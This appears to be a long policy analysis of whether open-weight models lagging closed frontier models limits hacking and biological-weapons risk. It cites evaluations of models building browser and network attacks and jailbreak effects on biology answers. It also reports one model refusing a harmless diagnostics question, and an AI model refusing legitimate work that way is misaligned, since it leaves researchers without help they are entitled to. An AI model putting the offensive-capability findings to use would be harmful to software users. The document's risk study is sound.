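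People who are reassured by the lag are in effect assuming that k is close to 1, while people who worry about thresholds are assuming that it is close to 0. If k = 1, faster progress with a steady lag leaves attackers further behind and less likely to succeed. If k = 0, faster progress brings the threshold closer, and the lag still delays the danger by only L months.

Pilz and colleagues expect k to vary by field, though they don't use the term. They warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model.

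The benefit of a lag also varies between targets within a field. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, contrast large technology companies, which can quickly use new defensive tools, with "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software and have few security staff. Even if a software supplier uses better AI to repair its products, a business isn't protected until it installs the repair. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release.

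An average value of k can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of all targets have k = 1 and half have k = 0. In the worked example, an attacker who picks targets at random succeeds half the time, while one who looks for the neglected targets succeeds 73% of the time.

The value of k can also change. Murphy and Stone recount earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more on hacking. Extra spending tends to favour attackers when the total is low and defenders when it is high, because a system that never changes has a limited number of flaws to find. Real systems do change, and each change can introduce new flaws.

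### Are real thresholds sharp?

Calculating how much time a lag provides assumes that a model is harmless below a fixed capability level and dangerous above it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that many capabilities work like this, noting that most performance thresholds are gradual. For example, language models' ability to write coherent text improved quickly but continuously.

Harms that take many steps can still have a fairly sharp threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected results from AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network:

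| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average rose in moderate increments, while full attacks went from succeeding in no attempts to succeeding in most within a few months. One likely reason is that a full attack requires every step to succeed. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing them all is 3% at 90% reliability per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but small improvements in reliability can still suddenly change what an attacker can accomplish.

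Where the line falls also depends on the token budget, because success on this network keeps rising as a model is allowed more tokens. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. By the same method, zero successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

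The level of capability that counts as dangerous also depends on the harm. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. The threshold should therefore be lower for worse harms, meaning that less help from a model is enough to cross it.

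The lag is still useful. If risk rises smoothly, open-weight models reach each level of risk L months after closed ones do. Suppose the monthly risk starts at zero at t + L and rises by the same amount each month until the defences are ready. The total risk is then proportional to (D − L)². With D at 36 months, increasing the lag from five months to ten cuts the total by 30%, compared with 16% if the risk jumps to its full level at once. The extra lag helps more when risk rises gradually because it means the open-weight models in circulation are weaker in every month before the defences are ready.

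If danger rises smoothly with capability, the case for treating one level as decisive is weaker, because a model just below the threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it.

### Choosing where to draw the line

AI companies have mostly set their danger thresholds by judgement, and Anterola and colleagues describe them as set "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking is based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much extra harm to expect, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for hacking.

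Other reviewers found similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined Anthropic's earlier thresholds and found that only one, on automated AI research, had a fairly precise number, and that the company didn't indicate how it would measure it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes companies for often not specifying whether they have a novice or an expert user in mind. A model could be well below the danger threshold for a novice and well above it for an expert.

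A more principled method would start from an acceptable level of risk and work back to the capability that produces it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, because estimating risks from AI is extremely hard. Anterola and colleagues tried working back from risk for hacking and had to supply many of the inputs themselves. They started with an estimate of $500 billion in annual damage from cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

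Companies have therefore sometimes acted without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That uncertainty is a reasonable basis for starting to prepare, since waiting for proof uses up the lag. If evaluators recognise a crossing three months late, F is −3, and with D at 12 months and L at five, the exposure rises from seven months to ten.

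Anterola and colleagues propose several graduated levels for hacking instead of a single threshold. A model would reach the lowest level when its success rate at full attacks on AISI's network was statistically distinguishable from zero, with the token budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. Under the test they chose, one success is enough, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A low first level is still useful because defenders can begin work before models become reliable attackers.

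### Will defenders use the time?

If defenders ignore a capability until the first open-weight model has it, F equals −L and the exposure lasts the full D months. In that case, the lag delays the exposure without shortening it.

There are signs that the time to prepare is being wasted in hacking, where the warnings have been clearest. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos Preview and other new models have sped up the discovery of software flaws, but that repairs have not sped up as much. Murphy and Stone observe that trailing-edge organisations tend to increase their security spending after a successful attack. Waiting may be sensible for a company that thinks an attack is unlikely, but it means the company doesn't use the lag to prepare.

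Some defenders also start late because they lack access. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with a group that included 11 founding partners, among them Apple and Amazon Web Services. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, sees a six-month lag as a possible window for defence but asks who counts as a defender. If an organisation needs the model to prepare and gets it only when an open-weight version appears, it faces the full D months of exposure. Many preparations don't require the model, though, such as installing updates, which anyone can do.

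Commey's model shows how little a window may achieve when defenders are slow and attackers have alternatives. A window succeeds if defenders deploy their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. The chance of success is:

m / (m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)·w))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, s is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and w is the length of the window in years. If defenders take two years on average (m = 0.5) and attackers take three months (s = 4), a one-year window has about an 11% chance of success. Making the window endless barely raises that chance, because attackers usually find a substitute first.

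The same formula can use an average preparation time in place of the fixed D in the earlier table. If attackers have no substitute, defenders finish within a five-month window 81% of the time when they need three months on average, 34% when they need 12 and 13% when they need 36. Even with the three-month average, they finish late 19% of the time. The percentages for long projects are probably too high. Commey assumes that defenders are equally likely to finish in any month, including the first, but a vaccine that needs a year of trials cannot be ready in five months.

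Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. The dilemma is less severe for preparations that would be useful wherever the threshold turns out to be, and governments can start these before anyone agrees which model is dangerous. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection of disease outbreaks, and plans for restoring services after a major cyberattack.

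## What happened when an open model reached a feared level of hacking skill?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its skill at hacking. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which matched it on some tests. If that level of skill was a danger threshold, serious harm should have become substantially more likely from late August on. This is the best test of the threshold argument so far, but it is imperfect because defenders spent those months repairing software.

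### The length of the window

Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, written the week of the announcement, describes Anthropic's plan. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, was open only to organisations that build or maintain critical software and included $100 million in free credits.

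Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. That puts the release of the weights at about 28 August, 4.7 months after Anthropic's announcement.

Few defenders had the model for exactly that long. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economic study of Project Glasswing, gives the dates on which different groups got access:

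| Defenders | Access to Mythos Preview | Head start on GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft | March 2026 | more than 5 months |
| Over 40 other organisations | 7 April | 4.7 months |
| IBM | 19 May | 3.3 months |
| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 2.9 months |
| Independent security researchers | none | none |
| Chinese and Russian companies | none | none |

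### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos Preview built 56 complete attacks on the Chrome test ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 built 50. With 410 attempts per model, the difference could easily be chance. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero.

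Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session Kumari describes, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40.

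CAISI, which sells no competing product, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier.

GLM-5.3's match with Mythos Preview doesn't cover every part of an attack. KrASIA reports that Z.ai acknowledged the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. By August, GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the level that people feared in April, but the best closed models were well past it. Z.ai's model card reports that GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 attack-building tasks in ExploitGym, with up to six hours per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

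Another comparison, by the evaluation company Vals, used two simulated company networks. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarising a report in WIRED, says a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

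A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make at least five times as many attempts with the weaker model. More attempts help if the weaker model fails by bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill the attack needs. Tests on two simulated networks are too few to show which kind of failure is more common.

### Six Firefox releases

The most realistic test of GLM-5.3 used current versions of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's public code before it ships them to users. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker who recognises a security fix learns about a flaw that is still in users' browsers.

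*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an unsophisticated attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit this gap. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours. An attack counted as a success if merely visiting a web page let the attacker copy a file from the visitor's computer.

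GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions in the study, at about $1,000 each. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, lists the versions, which were all the releases current between 17 September and 26 October. The model's fastest attempt took 12 hours. It worked without help after an opening instruction, and none of the companies hosting it for Epoch AI blocked the work.

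The $1,000 price is for each further attack once everything is in place. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal might need more or less preparation, but the first attack would cost more than $1,000.

The six successes also aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same separate, unpublished flaw as well as the newly published repairs. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

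Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on attacks against Google Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. But the result makes it hard to name a single danger threshold for hacking, because the same model, in the same weeks, was capable enough to break one major browser but apparently not another.

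### What defenders did with the window

Firefox's maker, Mozilla, was also among the companies that had prepared hardest. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A first search with Mythos Preview found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Some of the flaws Mozilla found with AI had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

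Mozilla cautions that a single severe flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because attackers have to get through several layers of protection. In Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly tried one route past those layers and failed. Mozilla had already changed the browser's design to close that route after human researchers used it. Such a change removes a whole class of attack, so it can keep working against models much stronger than those that existed when engineers made it.

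In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* drew an optimistic conclusion. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. The paper argues that attackers used to benefit from how hard flaws were to find, because they could spend months looking for one while defenders had to find them all, but that if AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can work through all of them.

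GLM-5.3's success five months later doesn't refute this as a long-run argument, since Mozilla had said in the spring that it hadn't yet found all the flaws. But hundreds of repairs hadn't made Firefox safe by the time GLM-5.3 succeeded, and each repair that Mozilla published before shipping it gave attackers a clue. A software maker that finds flaws faster also has to deliver updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow.

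Mosk compared 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it, using data on about 177,000 flaws made public between January 2024 and October 2026. The comparison assumes that, without Project Glasswing, the two groups' disclosures would have kept changing in the same proportion. Two checks support this assumption. Mosk found no difference between the groups' trends before the programme, and no effect when the analysis pretended that it had launched a year earlier.

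The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, which is encouraging because the extra discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write repairs.

It is less clear how much of this came from Mythos Preview itself. According to a summary of the study reproduced by Mediafax, the gain was only about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China. Those firms could use good American models that were already public, so the smaller figure may better reflect what restricted access added for a well-equipped company. But it covers only the first two months of the programme, because some of those firms may have joined in June.

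Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participating organisations' disclosed flaws within a month. Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double while the number exploited stays the same, the share halves to 0.7% even though no attacks have been prevented. Most of the fall could therefore be due to an increase in disclosures.

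The unchanged number is evidence against the fear that more disclosures would lead to more attacks, but it can't show how many attacks would have happened without the repairs. Most of the period also came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so the study is weaker evidence about what happened after the release. The study also records when companies published repairs, which may be long before their customers installed them.

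Early access to the model through Project Glasswing also benefited some companies that never had it. Many independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws to large companies. After the project launched, those who had worked only on the participating organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### The October disclosures

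Between 16 and 23 October, a series of serious security problems became public, and people in the industry began to speak of "Black October". *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, lists flaws in widely used software, including PHP, GitLab and the Plex media server. It also covers the exposure of keys that the Indian company eMudhra used to vouch for the identity of websites.

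The flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. PHP is a programming language that around 70% of websites reportedly use. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004, but nobody had built one that worked.

Calif, an AI security firm, found the flaws with help from OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz found them with its own. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif had working attacks in early August, before GLM-5.3's weights were available. The biggest scare of the autumn began with defenders using closed models, so it is poor evidence of what an open-weight release does.

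Details leaked before the fix was ready. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, and later millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution.

Confirmed damage was much smaller. According to Hacktron, attackers took full control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Criminals also used the Plex flaws to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Two weeks later, nobody had publicly reported an attack using GitLab's most severe new flaw or confirmed any malicious use of the eMudhra keys.

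PHP2Shell did limited damage partly because an attack built for one server rarely works on the next. When Hacktron tested how well AI could adapt the attack, frontier models succeeded in hours, while the open-weight models tested failed. Open and closed models had scored similarly on ExploitBench, but here the remaining gap between them made a practical difference.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

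A few weeks before these disclosures, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the fears about Mythos Preview had been wrong. Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a jump in risk. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level and its weights had been public for over a month, with little sign that much had changed.

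Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, lists the forecasts that this argument was meant to answer:

- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.
- Anthropic warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".
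- Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would have a rich supply of unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert considers this the most reasonable of the three.

None of the quoted passages gives a date or a size for the harm, so they are hard to score. Anthropic's is the hardest, because almost any outcome is consistent with a claim that something bad "could" happen. Lambert restates the fear as a testable prediction that current open-weight models will cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale. By that standard, the forecasters looked likely to be wrong.

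After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert thought that the software industry faced an expensive, forced change in how it works, and that the people who had predicted a period of instability deserved more credit. Lambert still expects people to muddle through, and reads the Firefox study as showing how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must still get victims to visit the malicious page.

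Lambert used the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release to judge what an open Mythos Preview would have done in April. That comparison has a weakness regardless of the October events, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had worked for nearly five months. Someone who downloaded Mythos Preview in April would have had the same tool as Mozilla on the same day, and would have faced a Firefox without most of that month's 423 repairs. The calm in September therefore doesn't rule out serious harm from an open release in April.

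### Why the feared disaster has not appeared

By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 14 weeks, and investigators had not publicly tied any of the autumn's best-known attacks to the model. People may have set the danger threshold too low, or the window may have given defenders enough time. The harm may also be slow to appear, or it may already be happening in ways that are hard to trace.

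**The threshold was too low.** Some experts suspected this from the start. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus bet in April that Mythos was probably not as bad as people said. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company switched both off for every customer to comply. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and an organiser of an open letter against the order. Stamos said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, but far from unbeatable.

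Chrome's resistance and the failure of open-weight models to adapt the PHP attack support this explanation. The Firefox result counts against it, because a tool that can break into a major browser for $1,000 makes some serious crimes easier. GLM-5.3 is probably above the threshold for some of the harms people feared in April, such as stealing files from individuals, but below the threshold for crippling infrastructure.

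**Defenders fixed flaws during the window.** Mozilla's repairs and Mosk's figures make it very likely that attackers found fewer flaws in September than they would have in April. But if this were the main reason for the calm, attackers should have struggled to break the software that defenders had worked on and succeeded against neglected software.

The evidence doesn't fit that pattern well. Mozilla worked harder than almost anyone, and GLM-5.3 still broke every Firefox release in the study. PHP's flaws went unrepaired for the whole window and for nearly eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, yet the first attempted attack Hacktron mentions was on 17 October. Repairs can't explain why Hacktron mentions no earlier attacks. A likelier reason is that attackers hadn't found a way to use the flaws.

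**Harm is slow to appear.** Fourteen weeks is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an intrusion and for someone to notice it. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions a case where attackers tampered with a software company's update servers between April and July. The case was still in the news in October. An intrusion that began with GLM-5.3's help in September could easily still be hidden.

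Slowness is a less convincing explanation when the attacks are crude and large-scale. Attempts against PHP grew into the millions soon after disclosure, so attackers act quickly once they have something that works. They also had access to the model, whose Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in a single month, though most were presumably harmless and some were repeats. If slowness is the explanation, harm from GLM-5.3 should keep growing through 2027 even if nobody releases a better open-weight model.

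**Harm is spread out and hard to attribute.** In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism reported the same month that Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

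People disagree about how much AI mattered in that theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element. The tool belonged to Binance, and the other steps needed no AI. An analyst could reasonably count the theft as harm from AI or as an old kind of crime carried out through new software, but in either case would have no grounds to blame an open-weight model.

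If AI's role is disputed even in a theft this large, investigators will seldom establish it in ordinary fraud or extortion, especially when the attacker ran a private copy of a model. Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, but it does not name the model.

This explanation is easy to abuse, because it lets people treat a lack of evidence as a reason for concern. Totals are a better guide than individual cases. If open-weight models are adding many small harms, overall losses or the number of flaws attackers exploit should rise faster than before. Mosk's count of exploited flaws did not rise for the organisations in Project Glasswing, but they are the best-defended part of the market. A similar count for small companies in 2027 would be much more informative.

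The evidence suggests that the worst forecasts have not come true mainly because the feared level of skill was too low to cause the harm they described, and partly because of the repairs. It is too early to rule out slow harm. The threshold argument still holds in a weaker form. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities did arrive after a few months, as the argument predicts, but the danger depended heavily on the target, and no sudden change followed.

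### Can defenders use the next lead?

Closed models have since moved much further ahead. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help, even though the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, never succeeded on this network.

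The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test was much harder than the small, weakly defended network that Mythos Preview beat in April.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one will reach this level between about April and July 2027. Some defenders are already preparing. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model for security work, and said that teams at Mozilla, Cisco and other companies were using it.

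For defenders like these, fixing flaws is now a bigger problem than finding them. Volunteers did much of the PHP repair work, and the official fix didn't cover older versions that many sites still run. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to intrusions were already under strain in October.

Some uses of the lead would have longer-lasting benefits than repairing individual flaws. Sundararajan describes Anthropic's work on formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification. By October, the company had checked more than 100 open-source software libraries this way and found errors that years of testing had missed. If a proof holds, a stronger attacking model can't find an exception to it, although it can look for flaws that the specification doesn't cover.

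Other improvements don't need a frontier model. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and get them to users faster. Defenders excluded from the closed programmes can use open-weight models, though published weights give them no head start on attackers. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, and it offers to scan the code of free-software projects.

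## Does trailing the frontier reduce the biological risk?

Biology is the strongest case for an absolute hazard because nobody can update the human immune system the way developers update software. Mozilla, for example, can repair a flaw in Firefox and get the repair to users within about a week. If an open-weight model helped someone start a pandemic, a better closed model elsewhere would do little to stop the disease from spreading.

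It is unclear whether any open-weight model gives that much help. There is good evidence that the best ones have nearly as much biological knowledge as closed models, but much weaker evidence that they help amateurs complete difficult laboratory work.

### Why better AI protects people slowly

Guerra writes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that the diseases behind the worst pandemics in history spread easily, killed many but not all of the people they infected, and were new to the human immune system. The 1918 pandemic infected roughly a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. Guerra worries that AI could help people design a pathogen that is equally new.

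The share of defenders' AI gains that reaches the target, k, is close to zero for immunity. People are just as vulnerable to a new virus the day after a company releases a better model as they were the day before.

More than 70 companies argued in an open letter that open models "broaden defensive capability", CBS News reports. They were writing about cybersecurity when they said that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei replies that defence takes a long time even in the best case, and gives as an example Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question. He also thinks China might cooperate on this, since a pandemic would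 threaten it too.

One reply is that defenders can stop an attack long before it reaches anyone's immune system. An attacker needs materials as well as information, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying and who they are. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures that would work together. They differ in how well they hold up against someone running a private copy of an open-weight model:

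| Type of measure | Number | Effect on someone with a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Weak if the user can remove the safeguards |
| Screening customers and orders for biological materials | 1 | Still works |
| Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | Still works |
| Monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs | 2 | Misses the private copy, but may catch other activity |

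Screening and outbreak response can improve even if AI does not advance, and they reduce the risk from any model, whether or not it is at the frontier. Screening would be less effective if attackers could order from a supplier that doesn't screen, and RAND finds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

Models may also help people get around screening. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, tests for this skill and recommends that developers limit it in every model. This risk depends partly on relative capability, because a supplier with better AI may catch an order that an older model helped to disguise. Trailing the frontier therefore has some lasting value during screening, but almost none once a disease is spreading.

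RAND warns that some of these measures will take years to build, much longer than the lag, so most of the benefit has to come from starting early.

### What would show that a model is dangerous?

Developers mostly use two thresholds for biology. The lower one covers models that could help novices. Anthropic's 2025 version applied to models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of mass casualties. The higher one covers models that could help people who are already capable, for example by greatly speeding up a weapons programme's research.

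Both thresholds are about uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A model's test score can't measure uplift because it leaves out what the person could have done with a search engine and what mistakes they would make in the laboratory.

The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial. Researchers would give one group of novices a model with its safeguards removed, give another group only the internet, and ask both to complete harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. If the first group succeeded much more often across the whole sequence of tasks, the model would probably be above the novice threshold. Some doubt would remain because nobody can ethically test the dangerous tasks, and the harmless ones might be easier or harder.

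Showing that a model is below the threshold is harder, because a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Anthropic faced this uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and added stronger safeguards. A company that publishes weights can't rely on safeguards in the same way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that evaluators should set the warning levels for open-weight models more conservatively. This is a notable concession from Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework and publishes some of the strongest open weights.

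Experts disagree about how much biological risk current models pose. In August 2026, Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Brent and McKelvey had already concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Brent and McKelvey treat good guidance as sufficient, while Guerra stresses how many practical steps remain after someone has it.

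### What open-weight models know

RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which involved knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

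CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed answer full of mistakes could have scored well, so the results show how willing the model was to answer but provide little evidence of how much its answers would help.

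Correctness matters more, and the best open-weight models do well on ordinary questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which an expert molecular biologist graded reports on a harmless medical diagnostics question. The best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each scored 85%, and Claude Opus 5's scored 75%. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one grader aren't enough to rank the models, but the refusal illustrates a drawback of strict safeguards. Legitimate researchers may turn to open-weight models because closed ones won't help them.

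Test scores are also less informative than they used to be. On a well-known set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Claude Mythos Preview. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that evaluators can no longer learn much about new models from many biology tests. Recent progress has mostly been on the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real-world danger. Open-weight models could therefore match closed ones on the older questions and still be well behind on these difficult tasks.

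Few developers of open-weight models do the testing that would settle whether trailing the frontier reduces the biological risk. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the standards it proposes, and most met none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of what happens after someone tampers with the model.

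Developers more often report refusal rates. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm. This figure is useful for understanding how Beam responds to ordinary users, but it doesn't measure what Beam could do for someone who has removed the refusals.

### Do novices do better in the laboratory?

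Models help novices a great deal when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, they did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they didn't always recognise a good answer or know what to ask.

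The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), found much less benefit from AI. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks that resemble parts of virus research. Those with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a task, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. Few if any participants in either group completed all the core tasks.

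This result is only partly reassuring, because the interval is consistent with a model making novices a quarter less successful or more than two and a half times as successful. Uplift is especially hard to detect when nearly everyone fails. Suppose 5% of unaided novices would complete a whole project and a model doubles that to 10%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 2025 trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten participants in total, so its lack of a statistically significant effect is unsurprising.

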